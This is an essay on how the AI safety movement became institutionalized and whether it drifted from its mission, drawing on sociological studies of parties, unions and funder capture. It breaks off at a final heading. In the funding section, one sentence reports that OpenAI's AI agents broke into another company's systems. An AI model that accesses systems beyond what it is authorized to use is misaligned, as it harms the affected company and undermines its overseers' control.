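# Institutionalization and mission drift in the AI safety movement

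## From outside warnings to an established field

AI safety is the field of research and advocacy that tries to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) found that researchers and organizations tend to reserve the name for catastrophic risks from future systems and treat bias, misinformation and privacy as side issues. They criticize this habit. A movement grew up around the narrower meaning. Its members believe that AI systems more capable than people could escape human control or help someone cause a catastrophe, and that the world is not ready.

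For about fifteen years, the AI safety movement consisted of a few small institutes, a handful of donors and an online readership. By December 2026, its members worked in the leading AI companies and in government institutes, and some were spending heavily on American elections. Sociologists call this process institutionalization, and they have long suspected that it changes the organizations that go through it. People in AI safety now accuse one another of having changed in this way.

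### Institutes and forums, 2000–2014

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the field's oldest organization in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Its original aim was to build a superhuman machine. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* quotes the purpose stated on the institute's tax forms for 2000 to 2006: "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Some time between 2000 and 2003, Yudkowsky concluded that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. According to Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, the institute spent several years mainly explaining the problem to the public. The institute raised money in small sums. In the winter of 2005–06, the investor Peter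 Thiel matched donations up to $100,000, and five years later Jaan Tallinn and Edwin Evans matched them up to $125,000.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University in 2005, initially for three years. In his insider's history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) counts only three salaried researchers besides the director in the early period. AI was not yet their main subject, and the first big project, funded by the European Union, dealt with the ethics of human enhancement. FHI also helped to start a group blog in 2006. Yudkowsky's posts there became the basis for LessWrong, the forum he opened in February 2009 and from which MIRI recruited. Also in 2009, Bostrom began a book on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential. Its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence*,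 in 2014.

These people were outsiders to government and to most academic disciplines, but from the beginning they were close to the people who wanted to build the machines. Demis Hassabis, who had just co-founded the AI company DeepMind, spoke at FHI's conference in January 2011. A few months later Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, joined a phone call in which Tallinn and Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell began an exchange about MIRI's work.

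### Grants, laboratories and governments, 2015–2026

The first large grants came in 2015. In January the Future of Life Institute, a Boston nonprofit, held a conference in Puerto Rico, and afterwards Elon Musk gave it $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar 2015) announced that the institute had chosen 37 teams that July to share about $7 million. Open Philanthropy had contributed $1,186,000. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* still refers to AI safety research as a "nascent field". Open Philanthropy gave FHI £13.3 million in 2018, and by July 2022 it had given MIRI more than $14.7 million, according to the forum entry *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

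OpenAI opened in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory that promised to develop AI for the benefit of humanity as a whole. In 2021 seven of its former employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic. According to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), they left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough, though personal conflicts also played a part. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and the company had a safety team before it had a product. Someone who feared advanced AI could now make a career at a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable models.

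Governments then began to act on AI safety. Britain set up what is now its AI Security Institute in 2023 and staffed it partly with people from the labs, and other countries copied it. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 included testing and transparency rules that safety advocates inside regulatory bodies had championed. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* lists these as fragile wins for an "inside game" of expert advice and well-placed jobs, because President Trump rescinded the order and the EU moved to dilute and delay its act.

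Even a seemingly secure place in a university carried risks. FHI grew to about 40 staff just before the pandemic. In 2020 Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze FHI's hiring and fundraising, and in April 2024 the institute closed. Sandberg blames the faculty's bureaucracy, though the faculty might give a different account. FHI's largest team had left the university in 2021 and continued as the independent Centre for the Governance of AI.

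In the autumn of 2026 the movement was more visible than ever, and more divided. On September 9 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention, which heads of frontier labs added to by calling for a slowdown themselves. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that by October political committees favouring AI safety had become a major source of money in the congressional elections, while a rival committee that began with more than $100 million had gone a quarter without a new donation. Anthropic went public on November 19 and ended the day worth about $1.76 trillion. More than 100 protesters, including Coxon, stood outside its headquarters.

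### How large the field is

About 1,100 people worked full time for AI safety organizations in 2025, roughly 600 of them on technical research and 500 on policy, advocacy and similar work, up from an estimated 400 in 2022. These figures are rough because they rest on a hand-made list of some 70 technical and 45 non-technical organizations, a few of which appear twice, with staff numbers that the compiler guessed from team pages and published work. The list misses many university researchers and Chinese groups, and it counts people at broad institutes who mostly study other things. Some of the growth since 2022 comes from listing more organizations. The true 2025 figure could plausibly be twice as high, and a wider definition of the field, such as Harding and Kirk-Giannini's, would raise it much further.

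Figures for single organizations are more reliable but less informative about the field as a whole. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that measures what AI models can do, had 35 staff in August 2026. Its founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that it could raise the money it needed and lacked only people, even at salaries of up to $503,000. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026) covered the interview for Chinese readers. Anthropic has more than 5,000 employees, but most of them do not work on safety, so including them all would make the field's total meaningless.

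Research output has grown faster than staff. In 2019, 9 of the 2,701 papers accepted at the three main machine-learning conferences dealt with AI safety (0.3%). In 2026, with one of the conferences still to come, 999 of 11,979 did (8.3%). A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract, so the counts are approximate, but sorting errors could hardly explain a 25-fold rise in the share. Only about 150 of the 2026 safety papers show a link to a known safety organization or funder, so most of the growth came from researchers outside the movement's institutions.

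Budgets are the hardest to estimate. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, describes a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that OpenAI brought in after its own AI agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. That grant is about five times what all 37 teams shared in 2015. Stan also cites a forecast by Coefficient's chief executive that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. The forecast covers every cause, not just AI safety, and depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public. It is a model's output, not a measure of the field's present size.

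Gates (2026), a former full-time organizer, writes in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* that groups trying to mobilize the public have had very little funding compared with the rest of the field.

### Success or defeat

Some see all this as success. FHI's founders set out to show that neglected subjects could be studied, and to hand them on to others once they were respectable. Sandberg recalls that topics which once drew "sneers of derision" became part of ordinary debate. On this view, warnings protect people only if someone in power hears them, and a safety researcher inside a lab, unlike a protester, can change a model before its release. Anthropic similarly argues that a company that is both careful and commercially successful pushes its competitors to compete on safety.

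Others see this as a defeat. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) argues that others should take the lead from effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that supplied many of AI safety's people. Felix De Simone of the protest group PauseAI US told Transformer that campaigners should not trust industry or let it set the narrative. A related worry is "safetywashing", in which a lab points to its safety research while it builds more powerful models as fast as before. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan in an interview that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

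The two sides agree on most of the facts. They disagree about what the labs and governments would have done if the movement had stayed outside them, which nobody can observe. Researchers are more likely to be able to answer the narrower question of whether particular organizations gave up their aims, and why.

### Terms, and a test for drift

*Institutionalization* is a neutral term for the process by which a movement gains stable organizations, paid staff, regular funding and accepted access to those in power. MIRI, for example, went from a $100,000 matching drive to receiving more than $14 million from a single foundation.

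*Mission drift* is a move away from an organization's stated aim, caused by its need for money, standing or access rather than by new evidence or changed circumstances. FHI's early researchers drifted a little when they took on less relevant topics to pay the bills. In *goal displacement*, keeping the organization going replaces the original aim altogether, as when a watchdog's directors judge every report by whether it will endanger next year's contracts.

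*Co-optation* occurs when an institution absorbs critics in a way that reduces their opposition without giving them corresponding power. A company co-opts a critic if it offers them a seat on a board that cannot delay a product, and the critic then stops objecting in public. *Accommodation* means adjusting demands or conduct to what powerful partners will accept. For example, a campaign might ask for voluntary testing because ministers refuse to discuss compulsory testing. This is not necessarily drift, because the campaign may still want compulsory testing and think voluntary testing is the quickest way to get it.

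To call a change drift, one must show that the organization stated an aim, later departed from it in word or conduct, and did so because of money, standing or access. The cause is difficult to show because there are three competing innocent explanations: the organization learned something, the world changed, or its leaders deliberately chose new tactics for the old aim.

In an invented example, a nonprofit that tests AI models promises in 2024 to publish every result within 30 days, whether or not the company likes it. In 2026 it extends the limit to 120 days. It may have learned from experience, because one of its reports had given attackers a working method and its staff decided that companies need time to fix flaws. Or it may have drifted from its mission, because a company that gives it early access to models had hinted that it might choose another tester. The new policy and the announcement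 about responsible disclosure would read the same in both cases.

The two explanations differ mostly in the details they predict. If the staff learned from the incident, the longer delay should cover findings that attackers could use, but not those that would only embarrass a company, such as its failure to run a promised test. The delay should also apply equally to companies that give the nonprofit nothing. Minutes and emails would show whether the incident or the hint came before the decision. Testers with no access to lose are a useful comparison because they saw the same incident without feeling the same pressure.

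To illustrate how such evidence adds up with made-up numbers, suppose an observer starts at even odds between two explanations: the nonprofit drifted under pressure, or it simply learned a lesson from the incident. The observer expects it to delay embarrassing findings eight times in ten under the first explanation and two times in ten under the second. Discovering such a delay moves the odds to four to one for drift. Suppose the observer then learns that testers without company access also adopted 120 days, which seems twice as likely if the incident really taught that lesson. The odds fall back to two to one. These odds justify only a suspicion of drift, and both causes may have been at work. If so, the question is whether the policy would have changed without the hint.

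The first part of the test is already harder to apply to real cases. In Open Philanthropy's account, MIRI's founding mission was to "help humanity prepare" for machines that exceed human intelligence, but the tax forms of the time gave its purpose as creating such a machine. Anyone who starts from Open Philanthropy's later wording misses the largest change in the organization's history. By 2013 the purpose on the forms was to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, and they mentioned building it only "as necessary". Yudkowsky had changed his mind about the danger by 2003, and Thiel's first matching drive began in December 2005, so the order of events suggests learning rather than drift. The reason for the final wording is less clear, because it appeared under a director whom Timelines credits with raising MIRI's reputation among donors, and a wish for standing may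 have influenced it.

The cause of the drift is clearer at FHI because its members named it themselves. Sandberg reproduces a complaint that "we have to chase academic funding pots" and do less relevant work as a result. When unrestricted grants arrived, the researchers went back to choosing topics by importance. A shortage of money caused the drift and a rich patron relieved it, whereas the usual fear is that rich patrons cause drift.

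The test is strict and will miss drift that left no written record. It will also miss changes in the movement as a whole if no single organization changes. If funders support a movement's moderate groups and methods, the movement becomes more moderate even though every group keeps its aims. Sociologists call this *channelling*, whether or not the funders intend to moderate anyone. The shortage of money that Gates describes among grassroots groups could be an example if funders passed them over because of their methods, rather than because the groups lacked people able to run them.

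## How movement organizations change as they age

Sociologists began to study mission drift before the First World War, when Europe's socialist parties had grown from small persecuted groups into large employers with newspapers, treasuries and seats in parliament. Max Weber described how a group that forms around an inspired leader needs rules, offices and salaries to outlast that leader. His protégé Robert Michels made a related argument in a detailed study of one party. Later sociologists combined their ideas into the Weber-Michels model, which predicts that movement organizations become more conservative as they grow and age.

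### Michels and the German Social Democrats

In *Oligarchy*, an extract from his 1911 book on political parties, Michels points out that ten thousand members cannot meet regularly, let alone debate every decision, so they have to delegate. At first the delegate is their servant. In the early leagues of Italian farm workers, a representative could not negotiate with employers until every member had signed a written authorization. But the work soon requires someone who knows labour law, speaks well and has the time, so the organization hires full-time officials. Members then lack the knowledge to check these officials and hesitate to dismiss them because nobody else can do the job.

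Full-time officials acquire interests of their own. Early German party agents kept their ordinary jobs and took at most a small, temporary payment for political work, but their successors lived on party salaries. Drochon's *Robert Michels, the iron law of oligarchy and dynamic democracy* explains that these salaried officials rose into the lower middle class, brought up their children there and shifted their loyalty from their old workmates to the party. Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024) likewise notes that the party made its officials relatively affluent even as it failed to change the wider society.

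In the last step of Michels's argument, the officials' interests change the party's goals. A party with buildings, staff and legal standing can lose all of them if it provokes the state. Its officials therefore come to prefer calm relations with the authorities. They keep the revolutionary programme in their speeches but put off anything that might disturb those relations. Michels thought this could happen without corruption. In Drochon's reading, he believed that the officials meant well and that the logic of organization turned the party from a means into an end.

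The German Social Democratic Party was a hard test of this argument because it professed internal democracy as well as revolution. It was also the largest and richest socialist party in the world, with about a million members by 1914. Michels found that in many localities the leaders took turns nominating one another as delegates to party congresses, and the members rarely objected. So many delegates were party or union officials that critics spoke of "congresses of the party officials". When a Young Socialist movement sprang up, the leaders disliked it at first, then took charge of it through a committee on which they outnumbered the young members two to one.

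Michels also looked at the school the party opened in Berlin in 1906 to train officials. Of 141 students, 52 already worked for the labour movement and 49 got a post in it as soon as they finished. The other 40 went back to manual labour, some with a grudge against the party. These numbers show how much a post was worth to its holder.

Michels's evidence on goals is thinner. According to the encyclopedia entry *Michels, Robert*, he was dismayed that the party made revolutionary statements but followed a cautious policy, which he blamed on calculations of parliamentary advantage. He later pointed out that the European socialist parties had failed to oppose the First World War, although their doctrine required them to. He argued that they could not resist the nation state because they depended on it for their existence.

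But a cautious policy is evidence of drift only if something other than the members' wishes produced it. Weber raised this objection in a letter of December 1910, after reading an advance copy of Michels's book. Leaders can be more radical than their followers, and much of the German membership seems to have wanted better wages and conditions rather than a revolution. Weber also doubted that domination ran only one way. Shoemakers have power over customers who cannot make shoes, but they also depend on those customers' money, just as party leaders depended on members' dues and votes. If the leaders gave up revolution because the members preferred reform, Michels was wrong about why the party changed. His own experience may have misled him, because he had been active mainly in Marburg, a university town where the few members were mostly artisans who deferred to educated men like him.

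Michels's "iron law" of oligarchy is also less rigid than its reputation suggests. The famous English sentence is "Who says organization, says oligarchy", but Drochon notes that the German original refers only to a tendency to oligarchy. Michels named two remedies in the 1915 edition. Education would make members better able to criticize their leaders, and competing parties, each with its own small leadership, would keep one another in check. He had dropped both as explicit remedies by the 1925 edition, and he came to support Mussolini.

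### Conditions instead of a law

The best-known attack on the model made competition central. In *Social Movement Organizations* (1966), the American sociologists Mayer Zald and Roberta Ash argued that the model combines three changes that can occur separately: an organization softens its goals, it turns its energy to keeping itself going, and power within it passes to a few people. They expected some oligarchies to become more radical, because leaders who care more about the cause than the members do are free to pursue it when the members are apathetic. Lenin's Bolsheviks are the obvious example, which Michels had to explain away in his second edition.

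Zald and Ash thought the direction of change depended largely on an organization's surroundings and on how it recruits. An inclusive organization accepts anyone who offers general support, while an exclusive one, such as a revolutionary party or a strict sect, puts recruits through a long trial period and then demands a lot of their time and obedience. Zald and Ash expected exclusive organizations to keep their goals longer, because they are better insulated from outside opinion. They also expected them to split more often, because people who care that much about doctrine are likely to quarrel over it.

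Organizations in the same movement compete for supporters and money, so their goals and tactics tend to follow the mood of potential supporters. By 1960, the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), which relied heavily on the courts, and the Urban League, which negotiated quietly with employers, were each about fifty years old. Then younger groups won attention and support with sit-ins and other direct action. Both older organizations became more militant, although the Weber-Michels model would have predicted that they would grow more cautious at that age.

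Zald and Ash accepted the model for one kind of movement, which they called "becalmed". Such a movement has found a niche and kept a base of support, but it has stopped growing and nobody expects it to win soon. When the cause no longer draws people in, leaders have to offer companionship or material benefits instead, and control over these benefits gives them control over the organization.

The Townsend movement is a fairly clear case of goal displacement. Francis Townsend, a California doctor, campaigned from 1933 for a federal pension of $200 a month for Americans over 60 and attracted a huge following. The Social Security Act of 1935 and the economic recovery removed much of the movement's appeal, but the organization carried on for years, holding more and more social evenings and selling vitamins and other products under the Townsend name. Changed circumstances can explain why people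 left, but selling vitamins makes sense only as a way to keep the organization alive.

The NAACP and the Urban League are enough to refute a law that allows no exceptions, but because Zald and Ash chose these examples themselves, the examples don't show how common exceptions are.

### Does organization help or tame?

For *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), William Gamson took a representative collection of 53 American groups that had challenged those in power between 1800 and 1945, and examined how their features related to their outcomes. *The outcomes of social movements* (Giugni 1994) describes Gamson's two measures of success. "Acceptance" meant that a group's opponents came to treat it as a valid spokesman for legitimate interests, and "new advantages" meant that the people it spoke for gained something during the challenge or soon after. Combining the two measures gives four possible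 outcomes.

| | New advantages | No new advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Full response: 20 groups | Co-optation: 5 groups |
| No acceptance | Pre-emption: 6 groups | Collapse: 22 groups |

Co-optation in Gamson's narrow sense was therefore rare. Groups that failed usually got neither a hearing nor results. This finding has limited weight, because a group that won a small concession and then gave up its larger demands would count as a full success.

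Gamson called a group bureaucratic if it had a written constitution, a formal list of members and at least three levels of organization. Of the 24 bureaucratic groups, 17 won acceptance and 15 won new advantages. Of the other 29, 8 won acceptance and 11 won new advantages. Bureaucratic groups did better on both measures, especially acceptance. It follows that co-optation (acceptance without new advantages) outnumbered pre-emption (new advantages without acceptance) by two among the bureaucratic groups, while pre-emption outnumbered co-optation by three among the rest. A follower of Michels would expect this pattern, but it rests on a handful of cases.

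The causal claim is weaker still, because a group that wins recognition finds it easier to recruit members and open branches, so success may produce bureaucracy. Giugni also reports that critics objected to the crude two-way tables, the large share of trade unions in the sample and the assumption that groups' outcomes were independent of each other. Several researchers reanalysed the data, which Gamson had published in full, and most confirmed that a group's own features mattered, above all whether it avoided internal splits and did not try to displace its opponents. Jack Goldstone's 1980 reanalysis instead found that organization and tactics had no effect, and that groups succeeded when broad national crises gave them an opening.

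Goldstone (2004) observed that, for Gamson, a movement that won acceptance could count as partly successful without achieving any of its explicit policy goals. People who worry about drift would see acceptance without results as a warning sign.

Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward drew nearly the opposite lesson from American protest. In *Poor People's Movements* (1977), they argued that poor people win concessions through disruption, such as strikes and riots, when elites are divided. Organizers then try to make the gains permanent by building a membership organization, which takes people off the streets and into meetings. The organization comes to depend on elites who support it only as long as they fear disorder. By the time the unrest has died down, it has lost its leverage.

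Gamson's figures do not refute this argument. He sampled only challenging groups, which left out disorder that belonged to no group, so he could not compare organized with unorganized protest. But Piven and Cloward concentrated on a few American upheavals in which disruption had visibly worked. *Organizational Issues*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, sums up the long debate that followed: organizations do have a taming effect, but they sometimes help groups win, depending on the context, the movement and the organization.

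In a study published in 1988, Suzanne Staggenborg followed 13 American groups that campaigned for legal abortion. She distinguished the entrepreneurs who start movement organizations from the professionals who later make careers in them. Professionals tended to introduce membership lists, voting rules and governing boards. These formal structures kept organizations going when conditions were unfavourable and made coalitions easier to form, since paid staff could attend the meetings. They also coincided with a shift towards institutional tactics such as lobbying.

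Piven and Cloward would see that shift as the taming of the movement. But the groups Staggenborg studied still wanted legal abortion, and after the Supreme Court established a right to it in 1973, lobbying was a sensible way to defend that right. A change of tactics is therefore weak evidence of drift unless the old tactics would still have worked better. Staggenborg's account suggests a greater risk, that a movement run entirely by professionals will last but be slow to invent anything new.

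### Unions that became radical again

This leaves open whether an organization that has become conservative can change back. American trade unions seemed unlikely to do so, because scholars had long treated them as the standard example of Michels's law, as Voss and Sherman (2000) acknowledge in *Breaking the iron law of oligarchy*. By the 1990s most local unions followed a "servicing" model, in which staff negotiated contracts and handled grievances for existing members while overall union membership shrank.

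Kim Voss and Rachel Sherman studied 14 local unions in northern California, each affiliated with one of three national unions that were then urging their locals to organize new workers more aggressively. They interviewed 29 organizers and officials. They measured change by how many staff worked on organizing rather than servicing, what each local taught its members, and whether it used tactics such as community alliances and public campaigns against companies.

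About a third of the locals had clearly changed. In the others, staff feared for their power or their jobs, much as Michels would have predicted, but members resisted as well. They had come to expect good service and were reluctant to take part in civil disobedience. Voss (2013), in *What it Takes for Unions to Enlarge Their Mission*, names three conditions that occurred together in the transformed locals:

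- a crisis that brought in new leaders, through an election or through intervention by the national union
- staff with experience in other social movements, with at least half of the staff hired from outside the rank and file
- money, trained organizers and sustained support from the national union, which sometimes removed the local's leaders and installed its own

No local changed without all three conditions. Because there were 14 cases and the researchers identified the conditions after they knew the outcomes, this is a good hypothesis rather than an established rule. The cases still show that conservatism in an old organization is not always permanent.

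The result complicates the hope that internal democracy will renew an organization, because some of the most radical changes came from above and bypassed elected local officials. By contrast, *Democracy, Militancy, and Union Revitalization, The DeMReV Model of Union Renewal* (2018) extends the model by arguing that reformers need democracy as well as militancy, because entrenched leaders tend to oppose them. It draws on the authors' own experience and a review of earlier campaigns.

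### Predictions for AI safety groups

Most AI safety groups lack the mass membership of the organizations Michels studied. The roughly 115 organizations in the 2025 count averaged about ten full-time staff, and their directors answer to boards and funders. These groups have no rank and file who must delegate to leaders and can then lose control of the organization. They more closely resemble what the sociologists John McCarthy and Mayer Zald in the 1970s called the professional social movement. Such a movement has paid staff and movement careers, and its money comes from outside grants or from "paper" members who donate but don't participate.

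Michels's argument about livelihoods could still apply to AI safety organizations, but they depend on different people. Dues gave the German party's members some hold over their officials, as Weber pointed out. In AI safety, funders and employers have most of that hold, so an organization should become more careful about offending them as its payroll grows. Staff probably fear losing their jobs less than party officials did. A dismissed official might have had to return to manual labour, while a researcher who leaves an organization like METR has skills that are in short supply. But the researcher's most attractive alternative may well be a job at a frontier lab, which is a separate reason to stay on good terms with the labs.

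The surge of public alarm in the autumn of 2026 is a chance to compare the theories. The Weber-Michels model predicts that the oldest and largest organizations responded least. Zald and Ash would expect them to toughen their demands, as the NAACP did, if more militant groups were competing with them for the same supporters. That competition may be absent, however. An institute that gets most of its money from one foundation competes mainly for that foundation's approval, and a change in public mood affects its income only if it also affects the foundation.

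Their idea of exclusive membership fits parts of the field. Many early recruits had absorbed years of argument on LessWrong before anyone hired them, which should make them slow to give up the original aim and quick to split over it. The departure of Anthropic's founders from OpenAI would count as such a split if one regards early OpenAI as part of the movement. Fast hiring from outside the community, as at Anthropic, should weaken this protection against drift.

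AI safety was still growing in 2026, and many of its members expected decisive events within a few years, so it does not look becalmed. Zald and Ash would therefore expect it to be less conservative now than it might become later, for example if regulation stalled while the grants kept coming. But short deadlines could also make the movement more conservative, because someone who expects a crisis in three years may accept almost any compromise that promises influence before then. None of the classic studies deals with a movement whose members thought they had so little time.

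Staggenborg's findings probably apply best to AI safety. As AI safety groups hire professionals, one would expect them to survive lean years more often, write more policy briefs, form more formal coalitions and meet more with officials. New tactics should come mainly from newcomers such as protest groups.

Gamson's measures are harder to apply. Acceptance is visible in appointments and invitations, but benefits are difficult to measure. The groups he studied wanted benefits for a definite set of people, such as higher wages for miners. AI safety groups want to prevent catastrophes, and nobody can count the ones that did not happen. Laws and safety practices have to serve as substitute measures, and they can be short-lived, as the rescinded executive order showed.

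Piven and Cloward's theory fits worst, because AI safety began with essays and research institutes and had no mass disruption to tame. The nearest equivalent might be skilled researchers' ability to refuse to build more powerful models. By analogy, safety teams inside the labs would make such refusals less likely by offering worried staff something useful to do. This is conjecture, and a safety team could also give its members the knowledge and standing to refuse more effectively.

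The theories are even less useful for understanding the labs themselves. A socialist party might own a newspaper or printing works, but it did not found a company worth more than a trillion dollars. A lab has customers and shareholders as well as a cause, and it competes with its rivals for revenue rather than for activists' loyalty.

Voss and Sherman's results suggest that an AI safety organization that has drifted would need a scandal or public crisis, staff from other movements, and support from someone with authority over it to return to its mission. AI safety has no national union that can remove a nonprofit's leaders, so that support would have to come from a board or a major funder. If the organization drifted to please that funder, it probably wouldn't get this support.

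## What funders did to earlier movements

A funder can change a movement by paying only for groups it already likes, even if nobody changes their mind. It can also lead groups to alter their plans in the hope of a grant, or tell them what to work on. These three routes (selection, adjustment and instruction) call for different remedies. More funders with different priorities would counter selection, unrestricted grants would reduce the pressure to adjust, and enough other income would let a group refuse instructions.

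### Telling the routes apart

Funders can channel a movement toward moderation just by choosing which groups to fund, even if no group changes. Suppose a movement has five moderate and five militant groups with ten staff each, and a foundation pays for twenty more people at each moderate group. The moderates' share of staff rises from half to three quarters. If selection explains such a shift, the funded groups' records should show that they were already moderate before their first grant.

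Groups adjust to funders internally, often before they receive any money and without anyone asking them to. Researchers could detect this by comparing what staff write to each other with what they write in grant applications. They could also study groups whose applications failed, which should have changed in the same direction as those that succeeded. The change should partly reverse when a group receives unrestricted money, as it did at the Future of Humanity Institute.

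Instruction from a funder is more likely to leave records, such as letters, grant conditions and budget lines. The group's new priorities should also match the funder's wishes and appear soon after the funder expressed them. But even a clear letter doesn't prove that the idea was the funder's, because a shrewd director may have suggested it first.

When funders select moderate groups, other groups can adjust their demands to get funding too. Cesar Chavez, the leader of California's farm workers, worried that foundations were giving to moderate farm worker groups in order to water down the movement's demands, so he sought foundation money himself. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Philanthropy Is Once Again Undermining Racial Justice Movements*, he ended up accepting a programme that ruled out any pressure in the "economic sphere", meaning pressure on the big growers. The article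 is an opinion piece, and it also mentions administrative work and other troubles in the movement, so the grants were probably not the only cause of the change.

### Money that followed protest

In *Channeling Black Insurgency* (1986), the sociologists Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert looked for such effects across the whole Black civil rights movement. They combined newspaper data on protests and other movement events with data on outside funding to find out whether professional organizations and outside money had started the movement, and whether elite funders later co-opted or channelled it.

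Funding followed protest and fell after 1973, once disruption had declined, according to the summary in the University of Wisconsin–Madison slides. This order makes it unlikely that grants caused the main wave of protest, although a few grants came early. *Elite Philanthropy, SNCC, And The Civil Rights Movement* notes that in 1953 the Field Foundation began to support the NAACP, and two other foundations began to pay for voter education at the Highlander Center, which later trained leaders for Martin Luther King's organization. The same essay quotes Jenkins and Halcli's broader study of foundation support for social movements between 1953 and 1990. They concluded that this support was "overwhelmingly reactive to indigenous protest activism", so the order seems to hold for other movements. But their conclusion is about when foundations gave, and a late grant can still change what a group does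 next.

Most of the money went to moderate organizations, and their share grew as protest continued past the mid-1960s. Jenkins and Eckert concluded that funders had channelled the movement's organizations toward moderation. But funders could have produced much of this pattern just by choosing groups that were already moderate.

The funders' motives are harder to establish. They may have feared disorder and hoped to buy calm, or protest may have drawn their attention to a cause they then wanted to help. Either motive would lead them to give after protests and mostly to moderates, who were easier to defend to a board of trustees. Herbert Haines's 1984 finding that militancy by radicals increased donations to moderates is also consistent with both motives. Some grants, however, fit only the second motive well. A few funders gave to organizations they knew to be militant, apparently to support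 them, and the money did not seem to distract the movement from its "Black power" agenda.

Robert Allen had reached a darker conclusion in 1969 about one of those organizations, the Congress of Racial Equality. He argued that the Ford Foundation used its grants to tame the group and moved it from Black power towards Black capitalism, as the political scientist Megan Ming Francis recounts in *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019). Both findings could be right, since a funder can redirect one organization without much effect on the number of events counted across the movement. Newspaper data also miss campaigns that groups quietly dropped, because they record what groups did in public.

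### How the Garland Fund paid for school lawsuits

Finding dropped campaigns requires reading the letters, and Francis read those of the NAACP and its largest early funder. She used this case to develop the theory of *movement capture*, in which a funder uses financial leverage to change a movement's agenda. She adapted the idea from economists' work on regulatory capture, where an industry gains influence over the agency meant to regulate it. In her theory, funders have the most leverage when an organization is young and has few other funders, or when its finances are unstable. They can tie money to a new goal or raise one of the group's existing issues above the others.

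The funder was unusually radical. Charles Garland, a Harvard undergraduate, refused an inheritance of about a million dollars because he objected to private property. Roger Baldwin, who had founded the American Civil Liberties Union, persuaded him to accept the money and give it away. The American Fund for Public Service, better known as the Garland Fund, opened in 1922 to support the labour movement and minorities. Garland told its directors not to set conditions or try to control the policy of any group they funded.

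In the early 1920s, the NAACP was mainly fighting lynching and mob violence. It got an anti-lynching bill through the House, but the bill died in the Senate. In 1923 it won *Moore v. Dempsey*, in which the Supreme Court held that a trial dominated by a mob is not fair. The Garland Fund's first grants to the NAACP, $2,500 in 1922 and $865.50 in 1923, paid for publicity for the anti-lynching bill.

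To measure the NAACP's priorities, Francis coded the minutes of eleven board meetings a year from 1911 to 1940 for mentions of racial violence, labour, education and voting. Racial violence was mentioned most in every year up to 1931, after which mentions of education rose sharply. The counts show when the board's attention shifted but not why, since any board will spend more time on a project for which it has just received a large grant.

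Her explanation rests on memos and letters. In 1924 James Weldon Johnson, who led the NAACP and was the Fund's only Black director, advised the Fund on how to help Black Americans. Of his five suggestions, he put the campaign against lynching first, a legal defence fund second, and a fairer share of public school money last. The NAACP could not insist on this order. Before the Garland Fund, no foundation had supported it and no donor had given as much as $1,000. Its legal defence fund held $1,068 in 1924.

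In May 1929 the Fund's directors abandoned Garland's principle. They agreed to stop taking applications and to pay only for projects that board members or their committees had sponsored. That October a committee of Johnson, the lawyer Morris Ernst and the editor Lewis Gannett proposed to spend about $300,000 on Black Americans' rights in schools, voting booths, railways and juries. The smallest item in the budget was $10,000 for work against lynching.

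Other directors had doubts about the cost, the reliance on lawsuits and the weak connection to labour. Johnson asked Walter White of the NAACP for a list of its work on Black labour. White replied in January 1930 with a list that began with racial violence and left out education. In March Ernst scolded White for being slow with a revised plan. White asked Ernst to be specific and promised, "I will give you what you want." Two weeks later White sent a draft that followed Ernst's suggestions, and said he had "no pride of authorship". The final plan asked for $100,000 for lawsuits over schools, segregated railway cars, juries and housing, and no longer included a campaign against lynching. The Fund's board approved it by six to five.

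Francis concludes more from these letters than they show. The March passages she quotes are about costs and drafting, and none mentions schools or lynching. They do show that White wrote according to Ernst's specification. Johnson also told White that Ernst seemed to want the "legalistic" plans "but you ought to make ours", so Johnson and White evidently had different ideas from Ernst's.

Francis reads White's slowness as quiet resistance, which is plausible because a Black official could hardly risk an open quarrel with a rich white patron in 1930. She rejects the rival reading, that the NAACP simply made a strategic choice to keep itself funded, as incomplete because it leaves out this inequality and relies too much on the funders' own words. But if both compliance and delay count as signs of capture, it is hard to imagine a letter that would count as evidence against capture.

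### A divided funder and a small grant

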